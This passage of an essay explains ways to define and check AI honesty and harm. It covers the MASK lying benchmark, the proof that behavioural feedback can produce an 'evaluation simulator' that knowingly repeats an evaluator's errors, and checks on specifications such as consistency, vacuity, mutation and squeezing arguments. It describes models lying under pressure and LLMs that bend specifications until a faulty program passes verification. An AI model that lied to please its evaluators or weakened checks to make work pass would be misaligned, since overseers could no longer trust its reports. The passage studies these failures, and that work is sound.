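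The most obvious concern about MASK is that its honesty score might actually measure accuracy. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models trained with different amounts of computing power. Accuracy rose with computing power (rank correlation 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the honesty score measured accuracy, it would have risen too, so this is good evidence that MASK separates the two.

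The negative correlation between model size and honesty score is weaker evidence that larger models are less honest. The score is 1 minus the share of lies among all examples, and a model can lie only where it has a consistent belief. Suppose two models each lie in half the cases where they have a belief. If the smaller one has beliefs in 60% of cases and the larger one in 90%, their lying rates are 30% and 45%. The larger model scores worse only because it has more beliefs to contradict. Since larger models gave more consistent answers, this effect could account for part of the correlation. Ren and colleagues remove the effect in another analysis by counting lies only among cases with a belief.

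The score may also reflect obedience. Many pressure prompts direct a model to play a role or promote a claim, so a model that follows instructions well will produce more falsehoods. To separate obedience from dishonesty, researchers would need to measure how well the same models follow harmless instructions and check whether the differences in lying remain after accounting for that ability.

The evidence for convergent validity is mixed. After GPT-4o had answered the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues asked it whether it had told the truth, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Excluding evasive answers, its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. A model that said it had lied every time would have agreed with the labels at least 49% of the time (44.5 / 90.5), because GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of all cases and was clearly honest in at most 46%. The observed agreement is well above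 that minimum, but it comes from one model. Both measures also rely on asking the model questions, so both could be wrong together if its answers misrepresent its beliefs. Agreement with thinking traces or internal probes would be stronger evidence.

Ren and colleagues also estimated how much each model values honesty, based on its preferences between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a report. Models that placed more value on honesty lied less. In another experiment, they told two Llama 2 models to be honest, and honesty scores rose by 12.2% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger. We would expect an increase whether the scores measure honesty or obedience.

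The labels contain errors. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic system on 86.4%. Small gaps between models, such as the 1.4 percentage points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

MASK also does not cover omissions. Nor does it check the intent in its own definition of lying, because the researchers tried to build that intent into the prompts. When a user asks for a false press release, the model does not intend the user to believe it, so it is not lying to the user under Sakama and colleagues' definition, though the text may later deceive readers.

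Evasion does not count as lying in MASK, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect honesty score, much as the empty list met the flawed sorting specification. A model that confidently invents a different figure each time someone asks also gets a perfect score, because it has no belief by MASK's method. Ren and colleagues report honest answers separately from evasions and cases without a belief, and readers need those figures as well as the score.

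### Why feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty

Developers could have a perfect definition of honesty and still not know how to train an honest system. Friedl and colleagues study "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback contains no mistakes during training.

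Suppose developers train an agent to say whether programs are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. Program 1 is correct, program 2 has an obvious fault, and program 3 has a subtle fault that the engineer would miss. The developers train the agent only on programs 1 and 2.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Correct | Faulty | Faulty |
| Honest agent that understands the code | Correct | Faulty | Faulty |
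| Agent that predicts the engineer's verdict | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

Both agents get full marks in training, so nothing in the feedback favours the honest one. Friedl and colleagues call the other an evaluation simulator. Their proof generalises the example:

1. Let *U* reward the answer that is most likely to be true, and let *Ũ* reward the answer that the evaluator would give.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, *U* and *Ũ* have the same optimal policies there.
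3. An agent that pursues *Ũ* everywhere is therefore optimal throughout training.
4. If the training strategy has no preference among agents that are optimal in training, it may produce this one.
5. In some situation outside training the evaluator makes a mistake, and there the agent repeats the mistake although it knows better.

The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in the environments they consider, every fully capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, because an honest agent would lose marks whenever the evaluator was predictably wrong. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the evaluator marks one answer in twenty wrongly at random, the true answer still earns the mark 95% of the time, so it remains the best choice.

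The impossibility result depends on step 4. A strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem does not give the probability of getting the simulator, so a training method might produce honest agents 99 times out of 100 without contradicting it. If the developers could show that their method favours honest agents, the theorem would not apply. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from interpretability tools, which would draw on an agent's internal states as well as its behaviour. That feedback would be useful only if the tools identified the agent's beliefs correctly.

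Step 5 requires an evaluator who is wrong in at least one situation, because otherwise both agents would always give the same answers. The formal setting also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues point out that without this assumption, it may be unclear what an honest answer is, since a question could concern something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

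The result also depends on defining belief separately from what the agent says. The simulator in the proof has a correct model of the world and differs from the honest agent only in its goal, so "faulty" is the most probable verdict on program 3 under its *M*ᴬ. Its answer of "correct" is therefore dishonest. Suppose researchers instead use MASK's method to attribute beliefs. They ask several neutral questions about program 3, and each time the simulator gives the answer the engineer would give. Because the answers are consistent, the researchers conclude that the simulator believes the program is correct and classify it as honest but mistaken.

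## Checking consequences by hand and by machine

MASK's method implies, without stating it, that the evaluation simulator is honest. People can derive such consequences from any formal definition without collecting new cases. If they firmly reject one of the consequences, the definition is inadequate for their purpose. Accepting every consequence they have derived is weaker evidence for the definition than a firm rejection is against it, because nobody derives them all.

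### Consistency

Axioms are consistent if at least one interpretation makes all of them true. This check comes first because anything follows from inconsistent axioms, so every later proof would succeed. A model finder is a program that searches for such an interpretation, usually among small finite ones. If it finds one, the axioms are consistent. If it doesn't, they may still have a larger model, and a theorem prover can be used to look for a contradiction.

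Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, describe LogiKEy, a workflow for checking ethical and legal rules with both kinds of tool. One of their examples concerns the European Union's data protection regulation. Writing O for "it is obligatory that", a simplified version has four statements about a customer's data:

1. O(lawful): the company must process the data lawfully.
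2. ¬lawful → O(erase): if the company has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. O(lawful → ¬erase): the company must keep the data if it processes them lawfully.
4. ¬lawful: the company has processed the data unlawfully.

The third statement comes from an agreement with the customer, not from the regulation. Benzmüller and colleagues first used standard deontic logic, a simple logic of obligation. In this logic, O(*p* → *q*) and O(*p*) together imply O(*q*), and O(*p*) and O(¬*p*) cannot both hold. Statements 2 and 4 imply O(erase), while 1 and 3 imply O(¬erase), so the statements are inconsistent. The model finder found no model, and a theorem prover derived the contradiction within milliseconds. The prover also derived that somebody is obliged to kill a person called Mary.

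The four statements are compatible in ordinary language, so the contradiction comes from the logic used to formalize them. A better logic has conditional obligations, where "*q* is obligatory given *p*" means that *q* holds in the best situations in which *p* holds. For example, three situations can be ranked from best to worst: the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them, processes them unlawfully and erases them, or processes them unlawfully and keeps them. The best situation overall is lawful, the best unlawful one includes erasure, and the lawful one includes keeping the data. All three obligations therefore hold, even if the company is in the worst situation. Benzmüller and colleagues report that their formalization of the example in such a logic avoids the contradiction.

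LogiKEy has three layers: a logic, a theory of the ethical or legal rules written in that logic, and applications of the theory to particular situations. A failure in one layer can lead the author to change a lower one, as happened here. The case studies suggest the tools are fast enough for this kind of experiment but do not measure how many errors the workflow catches.

A consistency check can show that requirements conflict or that the logic misrepresents them, though the author still has to work out which. It cannot detect a consistent definition of the wrong thing, such as the axiom for the robot that breaks arms on Wednesdays.

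### Vacuity

A specification can be consistent and still useless. To check for this, the specification's author looks for at least one behaviour that meets it and at least one that fails it. If no behaviour fails it, the specification rules nothing out. This search would expose a default utility of 0 in Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm, because nothing would then count as harm.

The search for a behaviour that meets the specification has to target specific useful behaviours, because doing nothing often meets it. Suppose a pharmacy assistant has two rules: a reply that recommends a medicine must list all its known side effects, and no reply may exceed 100 words. An assistant that never recommends anything follows both. But if a painkiller's side effects take 300 words to list, no permitted reply can recommend it. This conflict is found only by checking whether any permitted reply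 recommends that painkiller.

Conditional rules need one more search, for a case in which the condition holds. The rule "if a user mentions an allergy, the reply takes it into account" is true of any set of conversations in which nobody mentions an allergy, so proving the rule for those conversations would not show that the assistant handles allergies properly.

Vacuity checks catch only extreme errors. The Tuesday definition passes them too, since the robot does some things on Tuesdays and others on Wednesdays.

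### Theorems that should follow and theorems that should not

The author next tries to prove claims that should follow from the definition and claims that should not. The list for the pharmacy assistant included both kinds. If an expected claim does not follow, the formula may be missing some structure. The definition has left something out, such as the effects of true statements, if an unwanted claim does follow.

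It helps to write these lists before looking for proofs, because people can talk themselves into accepting a theorem once they have proved it. For example, the harm measure of Richens and colleagues implies that the default action never does harm. That sounds reasonable when the default is to give a placebo, but less reasonable when the default is for the hospital to treat nobody.

A failed proof attempt is hard to interpret because the specification may still be correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, describe a program that counts the cells in a growing shape. The shape starts as one cell, and each step adds every cell that shares a side with it, so the counts are 1, 5, 13 and so on. The program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the specification, and the verifier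 accepted it immediately. Given the requirement as well, GPT-5.5 described the shape step by step, with 4(*n* − 1) new cells at step *n*. This specification followed the requirement more closely and gives the same counts, but the verifier could not prove that they match because the proof needs induction.

When a prover fails to prove an expected theorem, a model finder can sometimes find a countermodel, an interpretation in which the definition holds but the theorem is false. This shows that the theorem does not follow from the definition, so a better prover could not prove it either.

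### Three treatments for tuberculosis

An unwelcome theorem can also concern several comparisons at once. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) derive one from a common definition of harm in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. They compare treatments for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active, using hypothetical figures and scoring outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Outcomes, with scores in brackets | Expected utility |
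|---|---|---|
| A: none | 1/6 die within a year (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| B: strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| C: weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Let *Y*(*a*) be a patient's outcome under treatment *a*, and *U* the utility of an outcome. Sawant and Stensrud compare two definitions of harm for a new treatment *b* when *a* is the existing standard of care:

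- *b* does counterfactual harm if some patients would do worse under *b* than under *a*: P(*Y*(*b*) < *Y*(*a*)) > 0.
- *b* does interventionist harm if its expected utility is lower: E[*U*(*Y*(*b*))] < E[*U*(*Y*(*a*))].

A randomised trial can estimate interventionist harm because this kind of harm depends only on the average outcome in each group. Counterfactual harm depends on how the same patient would do under both treatments. No trial can show that, so trials give only upper and lower bounds on the proportion of patients who would do worse.

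Sawant and Stensrud's rule for choosing between two treatments is to switch to the new one if at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse.

- B against A: half of patients develop resistant tuberculosis under B. Let *p* be the proportion of all patients who do so but would have died under A. They do better under B, so 1/2 − *p* do worse. Since only 1/6 die under A, *p* is at most 1/6, and between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients do worse. The rule favours B.
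- C against B: half of patients recover with side effects under B. A proportion *q* of all patients would do so under B but recover without side effects under C, and *q* is at most 1/6. The other 1/2 − *q* who would have recovered under B do worse under C, which is again between 1/3 and 1/2. The rule favours C.
- C against A: a patient does better under C only if she would have died under A or if C cures her. Each of these groups is 1/6 of patients, so together they make up between 1/6 (if they are the same patients) and 1/3 (if no patient is in both). Between 2/3 and 5/6 do worse under C, and the rule favours A.

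The rule therefore favours B over A, C over B, and A over C. Someone who follows it one trial at a time ends up with a treatment that leaves most patients worse off than no treatment. If a patient's outcomes under different treatments are independent, 7/12 of patients do better under B than under A, 7/12 under C than under B, and 25/36 under A than under C.

### Which definition does the example refute?

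All three comparisons can be true together. They are a problem only if a ranking of treatments must be transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The rule of comparing how many patients gain with how many lose fails this requirement. The first definition doesn't rank treatments. Under it, A and B each do harm relative to the other, because some patients would do worse under A and others would do worse under B.

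Interventionist harm cannot produce a cycle, because each treatment has a single expected utility. But in the same example it has the unwelcome consequence that C does no harm relative to A, because both have an expected utility of 3.5, even though a doctor who switched everyone from A to C would leave at least two thirds of them worse off. An entry in the pharmacy list also rules out inferring "the reply did not harm Ana" from "the reply helped Ben more than it hurt Ana". A definition that compares population averages is unsuitable for that list because it cannot determine whether any particular person was harmed.

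The choice of utilities matters as well. Sawant and Stensrud give two other scales that rank the six outcomes in the same order:

| Utilities, worst outcome to best | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.17 | 6 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.67 | 5 | 5.83 |

Treatment B comes first on one scale and last on the other. Sawant and Stensrud point out that a suitable scale can produce any ranking of the three treatments. A developer who chose the scale after seeing the results could therefore make any of them appear free of interventionist harm. The example shows that counting winners and losers fails as a way to choose among several treatments, but it does not rule out using either definition for other purposes.

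Sawant and Stensrud cite Richens and colleagues among those who use counterfactual harm, but the Richens measure differs from the definition in the example. It weighs the size of each loss and can use the same default for every treatment. With A as the default, A's expected harm is 0. Patients harmed by B fall from 4 to 2, so B's expected harm is 2 × (1/2 − *p*), which lies between 2/3 and 1. Patients harmed by C fall from 4 to 3, so C's expected harm lies between 2/3 and 5/6. The trial data do not determine whether B or C is more harmful, but each treatment has a single expected harm, so no cycle is possible.

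Sawant and Stensrud attribute the cycle to ignoring the size of losses, but it also requires a default that changes between comparisons. Keeping one default removes the cycle even when sizes are ignored. With A as the default, the proportion of patients who do worse than under A is 0 for A, at most 1/2 for B and at least 2/3 for C, which is a consistent ranking. Weighing sizes also removes the cycle, even if the default changes with each comparison. Benefit minus harm then equals the difference in expected utility, which is 0 for every pair here, and differences between fixed numbers cannot form a cycle.

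The result therefore does not apply to the Richens measure with one fixed default, but the example shows a weakness of that measure, which is that the default can determine the agent's choice. Richens and colleagues' agent subtracts λ times the expected harm from the expected utility. All three treatments have the same expected utility and only the default has no expected harm, so the agent always chooses the default. With A as the default it gives no treatment, and with B as the default it gives strong antibiotics.

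### Models for people to inspect

Authors working by hand can derive only the consequences they think of. A model finder can produce examples that nobody thought of, and people can then judge whether the specification treats them correctly. Alloy, a language for describing structures such as databases, comes with a tool that searches for all examples up to a chosen size and draws them.

In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) discuss the requirement "only students can be enrolled in courses". The most common mistake among their students was to write that no professor is enrolled in any course. The mistake becomes obvious when the tool draws a person who is both a professor and a student, which the underlying model allows. The requirement lets this person enrol but the formula doesn't, so the formula is too strict. It is also too permissive,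 because it lets someone who is neither a professor nor a student enrol.

Small models of harm are simple enough to search by hand. Suppose an act *A* took place, a threat *T* may depend on *A*, and a bad outcome *D* may depend on both. Each variable is 0 or 1. There are 4 ways for *T* to depend on *A* and 16 ways for *D* to depend on *A* and *T*, which gives 64 models. With the good outcome as the default, the but-for test and Beckers and colleagues' definition give different results in four of the 64 models. In all four, *D* happened, and it would not have happened if *A* had been different and *T* the same. But changing *A* also changes *T*, and then *D* happens anyway.

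The heart attack before the cannonball and the officer who lets the soldier drown both fit this pattern, and they have the same equations if we leave out the intermediate variables. A model finder would output those equations once, without either story. A person who looked only at the equations could approve the verdict while thinking of the heart attack and not notice that it also means the officer is to blame. Each model therefore needs several stories before people judge it.

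### Tests written by a language model

Authors can also write test cases first and run them each time the specification changes. A positive test describes a situation that the specification should allow, so it can reveal a specification that is too strict. A negative test describes a situation that the specification should reject, so it can reveal a specification that is too permissive.

Writing such tests in Alloy is laborious, so Cunha and Macedo asked GPT-5 to write them for 43 requirements from teaching exercises. With several worked examples in the prompt, 96% of its tests were valid, compared with 46% without examples. Cunha and Macedo then ran the tests on thousands of incorrect specifications submitted to the exercise website. With one positive and one negative test per requirement, the tests missed an average of 38% of the incorrect specifications. With five of each, the average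 fell to 6.43%, but the tests caught every incorrect specification for only five requirements. These averages exclude requirements for which GPT-5 wrote any invalid test, so they may somewhat understate how many incorrect specifications its tests miss.

Three runs produced 14 invalid tests, which disagreed with the official answer. Nine of these concerned the requirement "a professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had, but in the official answer colleagues are professors who teach a course together. If the same reader writes both the specification and the tests, a misreading like this will appear in both and no test will fail.

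### Mutation

A mutation is a small deliberate change. The author can change the behaviour and see whether the specification still accepts it, or change the specification and see whether any test fails.

The first method exposed the flaw in the specification for finding the elements common to two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". GPT-4 had written it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its main condition was

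*x* ∈ result ⇒ (*x* ∈ *a* and *x* ∈ *b*).

For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right result is [2, 3]. The condition correctly fails if we change the result to [2, 3, 5], but it still holds if we change it to the empty list. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ fixes this, because 2 is in both lists and so has to be in the result. Lahiri describes an automated check that works this way, and reports that across the whole evaluation it also found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones with copy-and-paste errors. Absurd outputs are easy to reject, and he adds that the changes should resemble mistakes that people or AI systems really make.

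For the pharmacy assistant, the method might start with a reply that advises two tablets up to four times a day, and a customer who follows it safely. Changing "four" to "eight" doubles the maximum daily dose. If the customer follows the new advice and damages her liver, the verdict should change to harm. Rewording the reply without changing the advice should not change the verdict.

An author can also test the list of cases by changing the definition. Suppose the author deletes condition H3 from the definition of strict harm, and the verdicts on all the listed cases stay the same. The list then provides no evidence for H3, and the author needs to add a case whose verdict depends on H3, such as the self-driving car.

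In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used mutation to grade specifications for 164 short programming tasks. They took correct outputs from an existing test collection, about 756 per task, and got ten incorrect ones by making small changes to a correct program. A specification passed if a language model could prove that the specification accepted every correct output and could not prove that it accepted any incorrect one. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced passing specifications for 28% of the tasks. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentage is weak evidence about current systems.

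The low score also partly reflects weak provers. When Yang and colleagues used specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best prover could confirm all the correct outputs for only 30% of tasks. Every specification that passed the check on correct outputs also passed the check on the incorrect ones. The specifications may have been precise, but the check may also have missed some faults, because it counted a specification as too permissive only if a language model first judged that it accepted an incorrect output and then proved that it did.

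### Specifications that copy the program's mistakes

A specification may just describe what a system does if its writer has seen that system. Wang and colleagues tested this on programming-contest problems. They gave three language models a requirement and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were incorrect, so they should fail verification against a specification that follows the requirement.

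Each model produced a specification faithful to the requirement for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. Most of the unfaithful specifications also failed verification, because of syntax errors or other mistakes. But some let an incorrect program pass. Across the three models, 111 specifications had adopted the program's mistake and 74 were too weak to detect it. These counts are approximate because Wang and colleagues classified the specifications automatically, by running test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgements on a sample of 150.

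Some tools let a language model revise its specification until verification succeeds. A failed verification is a useful hint that the specification needs work if the program is correct, but if the program is faulty, it can lead the model to revise the specification to match the fault. A developer who keeps adjusting a definition of harm until she can prove her system harmless runs the same risk, even if every adjustment seems reasonable. She can reduce it by fixing the definition before anyone attempts a proof, or by having it written by someone who has not seen how the system behaves.

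### Who decides when there is no reference program

These studies could count errors because each had a standard of correctness outside the specification. In the Alloy study, this was an official formula for each requirement. Cunha and Macedo had to argue that the official formula was the most reasonable reading of an ambiguous requirement, but once they accepted it, every test had a definite result. Yang and colleagues had correct programs and trusted test cases, and Wang and colleagues had programs that the contests had marked as right or wrong.

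When a formal definition of harmlessness disagrees with a test, either could be wrong, and there is no general standard for deciding which. For example, a language model might write a test about a truthful but distressing answer to a dying user and label it "no harm", while the definition classifies the answer as harm. Held-out cases can settle such disagreements only where someone has recorded a clear verdict.

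The checks therefore carry over to definitions of harm to different degrees. Consistency and vacuity checks work just as they do for programs, because they do not need a reference answer. Mutation shows whether a verdict changes, but people have to decide whether it should. The percentages do not carry over. Cunha and Macedo had to know which specifications were incorrect to calculate that 6.43% of them went undetected, and nobody has a list of incorrect definitions of harm.

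*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) describes another method that needs adapting. An AI system writes a plain-language specification of existing code, and a second system rebuilds the code from that specification alone. Paltenghi and Chandra then compare the two versions using tests, a list of required properties and an overall judgement. On 72 real programming tasks, the rebuilt code averaged 5.06 out of 6. In one example, code rebuilt from the AI system's specification scored 6, while code rebuilt from the developer's own summary of the change scored 0.5 because the summary left out rules such as how to count different kinds of failure.

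To test a definition of harm, its author could ask people who have not discussed it to apply it to a set of stories. If they reach different verdicts, the definition leaves something unstated. If they agree with each other but not with the judges, the definition is clear but inadequate. This comparison uses the judges' verdicts in place of the original code, so it works only for stories on which the judges agree.

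## Proving how two definitions are related

Researchers can compare a definition of harm with another definition, as well as with people's verdicts. Comparing formal definitions requires no judges, because researchers can prove how the two are related.

### Four relations

Let *A* be the set of acts that one definition counts as harm, and *B* the set that another counts as harm.

| Relation | In symbols | What it supports |
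|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | *A* = *B* | A proof that a system avoids one also covers the other, and a counterexample to one refutes both. |
| Implication | *A* ⊆ *B* | A proof that a system avoids *B* shows that it avoids *A*. If *B* misses a clear harm, so does *A*. |
| Agreement on a class *C* | *A* ∩ *C* = *B* ∩ *C* | Within *C* the definitions are interchangeable, so only cases outside *C* can favour one of them. |
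| Incomparability | *A* ⊄ *B* and *B* ⊄ *A* | Each definition includes an act that the other leaves out. If people have a clear verdict on such an act, one definition is wrong about it. |

None of these relations shows that either definition is adequate. For example, "an act is harmful if it happens on a Tuesday" is equivalent to "an act is harmful if it happens on the day after a Monday", but neither is a useful definition of harm.

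A proof of equivalence also depends on its background assumptions. Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, traces such proofs back to work on Euclid's parallel postulate, for which later geometers proposed substitutes such as Playfair's axiom. In modern terms, the background assumptions form a base theory *T* that proves φ ↔ ψ, and the result is trivial if *T* already proves or refutes φ. For example, if a model assumes that nobody's health ever changes, all definitions that require a loss of health are equivalent, because none of them applies.

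Harm and strict harm, as Beckers and colleagues define them, agree on a restricted class of models, those with only two outcomes. An act is a strict harm only if the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome. If the only outcomes are "injured" and "unhurt", nothing is worse than being injured, so every harm is also a strict harm. The definitions can differ only when there is a third outcome, as with the self-driving car that hit a fence to avoid a worse collision. A developer whose model records only whether someone was injured therefore cannot use it to choose between the two definitions.

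### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Proofs about formal definitions can sometimes also settle what an informal notion covers. *Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) describes the general method, which comes from Georg Kreisel. Suppose that everything meeting a formal condition *S* clearly falls under the informal notion, and that everything falling under the notion clearly meets another formal condition *N*. The notion then lies between *S* and *N*. That alone is not very informative. For example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but many men are between those heights. But if a theorem shows that everything meeting *N* also meets *S*, the notion covers exactly what the two conditions cover.

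Kreisel applied this method to logical validity. The arguments in question are those that people can write in first-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". Informally, such an argument is valid in virtue of its form if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever the world contains and whatever the non-logical words mean. Kreisel's argument has three steps:

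1. **If an argument has a formal proof, it is valid.** This premise is informal. Each rule of proof clearly preserves truth, and so does any chain of such rules.
2. **If an argument is valid, it has no countermodel in the natural numbers.** This premise is also informal. A countermodel in the numbers is a way of reading the argument as being about numbers that makes its premises true and its conclusion false.
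3. **If an argument has no countermodel in the natural numbers, it has a formal proof.** This is a mathematical theorem, which follows from the usual proof of the completeness theorem for first-order logic.

As an example of step 2, take the argument "all dogs are animals, all cats are animals, so all dogs are cats". If "dog" means a multiple of 4, "cat" a multiple of 6 and "animal" an even number, both premises are true, but the conclusion is false because 4 is not a multiple of 6. The argument is therefore invalid.

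The three steps form a circle, so the provable, the valid and those without a numerical countermodel are the same arguments. The informal notion was vague about what "whatever the world contains" allows, such as how large a collection of objects can be. Kreisel did not need to settle this, because step 2 requires only that the natural numbers be among the permitted collections, which hardly anyone would deny.

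### Which informal notion the argument captures

Smith reads a passage by the philosopher Hartry Field as concluding that Kreisel captured *the* intuitive notion of validity. He warns against this conclusion because he doubts that there is a single such notion. He thinks ordinary intuitions do not settle whether it is valid to infer that a cup contains H₂O because it contains water, or whether everything follows from a contradiction even when the premises are irrelevant to the conclusion.

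He therefore distinguishes three levels: a jumble of everyday ideas, an informal notion sharpened from them in one way, and the formal definitions. Kreisel's argument connects only the second and third levels. People who insist on relevance sharpen the everyday ideas differently, and the argument gives them no reason to change their minds. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* similarly argues that such arguments fail to single out one informal notion of validity, and takes this to support a form of logical pluralism, the view that more than one notion of validity is correct.

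The list for the pharmacy assistant belongs to the second level, because its author made the notion of harm more precise in one of several possible ways, by choosing a sense of the word, a scope and a panel of judges. Even a successful squeezing argument would only show what harm in that sense covers.

### Aristotle's syllogisms and four semantics

Step 2 can also be doubtful for a sharpened notion. *Validity, the Squeezing Argument and Alternative Semantic Systems* (Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes, 2010) studies Aristotle's logic of four kinds of sentence: "all *x* are *y*", "no *x* are *y*", "some *x* are *y*" and "some *x* are not *y*". John Corcoran wrote a proof system for this logic and showed that it is sound and complete for a particular semantics, meaning that it proves exactly the arguments valid under that semantics. In Corcoran's semantics, each term represents a non-empty set,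 and "all *x* are *y*" is true if the first set lies inside the second.

The same proof system is also sound and complete for at least three other semantics. One interprets terms as elements of an ordered structure, another interprets them as pairs of coprime whole numbers (an idea of Leibniz's), and a third uses first-order models. Completeness therefore does not single out any of the four.

They are not equivalent, though. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes show that the two disagree once the language is extended, for example with negative terms such as "non-dog" or with sentences that use the same term twice. Corcoran's language does not include "all dogs are dogs", and none of his rules requires it to be true. An interpretation can therefore obey every rule and still make the sentence false, whereas in Corcoran's semantics it is always true.

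Step 2 rests on the premise that every countermodel is a genuine counterexample. But an interpretation in which some dogs are not dogs doesn't describe a real possibility, so it is a poor reason for calling an argument invalid. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes conclude that this premise is much weaker when a notion doesn't already have an obvious mathematical structure, the way arithmetic has the natural numbers.

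This objection weakens the case for step 2 but doesn't show that step 2 is false. All four semantics give the same results within Aristotle's original language, so step 2 is true for all of them or for none. Someone can still complete the squeeze, but only by defending one of the semantics, which the completeness theorem doesn't do.

### Computability

Equivalent definitions played a large part in the case for the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a function on whole numbers can be computed by an algorithm if and only if it is recursive. A function is recursive if it can be built from a few simple functions by a few operations, such as searching for the first number that passes a test. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and the functions such machines can compute are exactly the recursive ones. Other definitions give the same set of functions.

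Dean and Kurokawa quote Kreisel's remark that the notion of a mechanical process is stable, meaning that apparently different formulations lead to the same results. Smith accepts this as support for the thesis but says that it is not a proof.

A smaller class of functions shows why. The primitive recursive functions also have more than one definition. For example, they are the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is settled before each loop begins. But an algorithm can list all the one-input functions of this kind as *f*₀, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and then compute

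*g*(*n*) = *fₙ*(*n*) + 1.

This function differs from every *fₙ* at the input *n*, so it is not on the list even though an algorithm can compute it. All the equivalent definitions of "primitive recursive" are therefore too narrow as definitions of "computable", and we could not have learned this from their equivalence.

Turing's analysis is more persuasive than a list of equivalent definitions because it gives a reason to think that no algorithm can compute anything that the definition excludes. The reason comes from the limits of a person following an algorithm. She can distinguish only finitely many symbols, since with infinitely many some would look almost identical. She can take in only a limited part of her written work at once, and can move only a limited distance to the next part.

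In Smith's *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), these limits become part of a squeezing argument:

1. **If a function is recursive, an algorithm can compute it.** This is informal but uncontroversial, because a Turing machine's program is itself a list of simple instructions.
2. **If an algorithm can compute a function, the function is KU-computable.** This is informal too, and it uses a very general description of algorithms by Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii.
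3. **If a function is KU-computable, it is recursive.** This is a theorem. Each stage of the computation has a code number, and a recursive function can calculate the successive codes and find the first stage at which the computation has halted.

In step 2, Smith uses Kolmogorov and Uspenskii's model instead of Turing's machine because people often add and discard pages as they calculate, while the machine's tape has a fixed shape. Kolmogorov and Uspenskii allow any network of cells, and each step can change the symbols and links in one patch of it. They require only finitely many symbols and instructions and, for each algorithm, a limit on the number of links from a cell, the size of the patch and the distance to the next patch.

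The condition still allows a single step to rearrange a patch the size of a galaxy, which nobody would call simple, but a necessary condition may include too much as long as it leaves nothing out. Smith acknowledges that calling the argument a proof of the thesis is a minority view. Most of the argument's persuasive force comes from step 2, where someone has to explain why the definition can't leave anything out.

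### An attempted squeeze on harm

The same method can be tried on harm. The following conditions are an illustration, not a published proposal. They compare the health of the pharmacy assistant's customer with what it would have been if the assistant had not replied, and with what it would have been if the assistant had replied as a competent pharmacist would have.

**Sufficient condition.** Suppose a reply harms the customer if she would have been healthier in both other situations, and would also have been healthier if her use of medicines had changed to what it would have been in each of those situations and everything else had stayed the same. The second requirement excludes cases where the assistant quotes the wrong price, which delays her by a minute, and a car hits her as she leaves. She would have avoided the car in either other situation, but few people would say that the reply harmed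 her.

**Necessary condition.** A reply harms her only if she would have been healthier in *at least one* of the other situations, where we may hold other facts as they actually were. Holding facts fixed covers cases with a backup cause. Suppose the assistant recommends a double dose, but her husband would have given her the same dose whatever she read instead. She would have been no healthier in either of the other situations unless we hold fixed that he did nothing. Allowing any such fact to be held fixed makes the condition very broad, but like the one from Kolmogorov and Uspenskii, it only has to avoid leaving anything out.

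There are four possible patterns for a customer who falls ill after the reply, if we set aside the accident and the backup cause:

| If there had been no reply | After a pharmacist's reply | Conditions met | Example from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Well | Both | She takes a double dose and damages her liver. |
| Well | Ill | Necessary only | The best medicine has a rare side effect. |
| Ill | Well | Necessary only | The reply gives a price but no warning. |
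| Ill | Ill | Neither | She catches a cold from her brother. |

The customer who loses sleep after a truthful answer about cancer is in the second row. The three clear harms meet both conditions, the three disputed cases meet only the necessary one, and the three cases of no harm meet neither. This is not evidence for the conditions, because anyone who has read the nine cases can write conditions that fit them.

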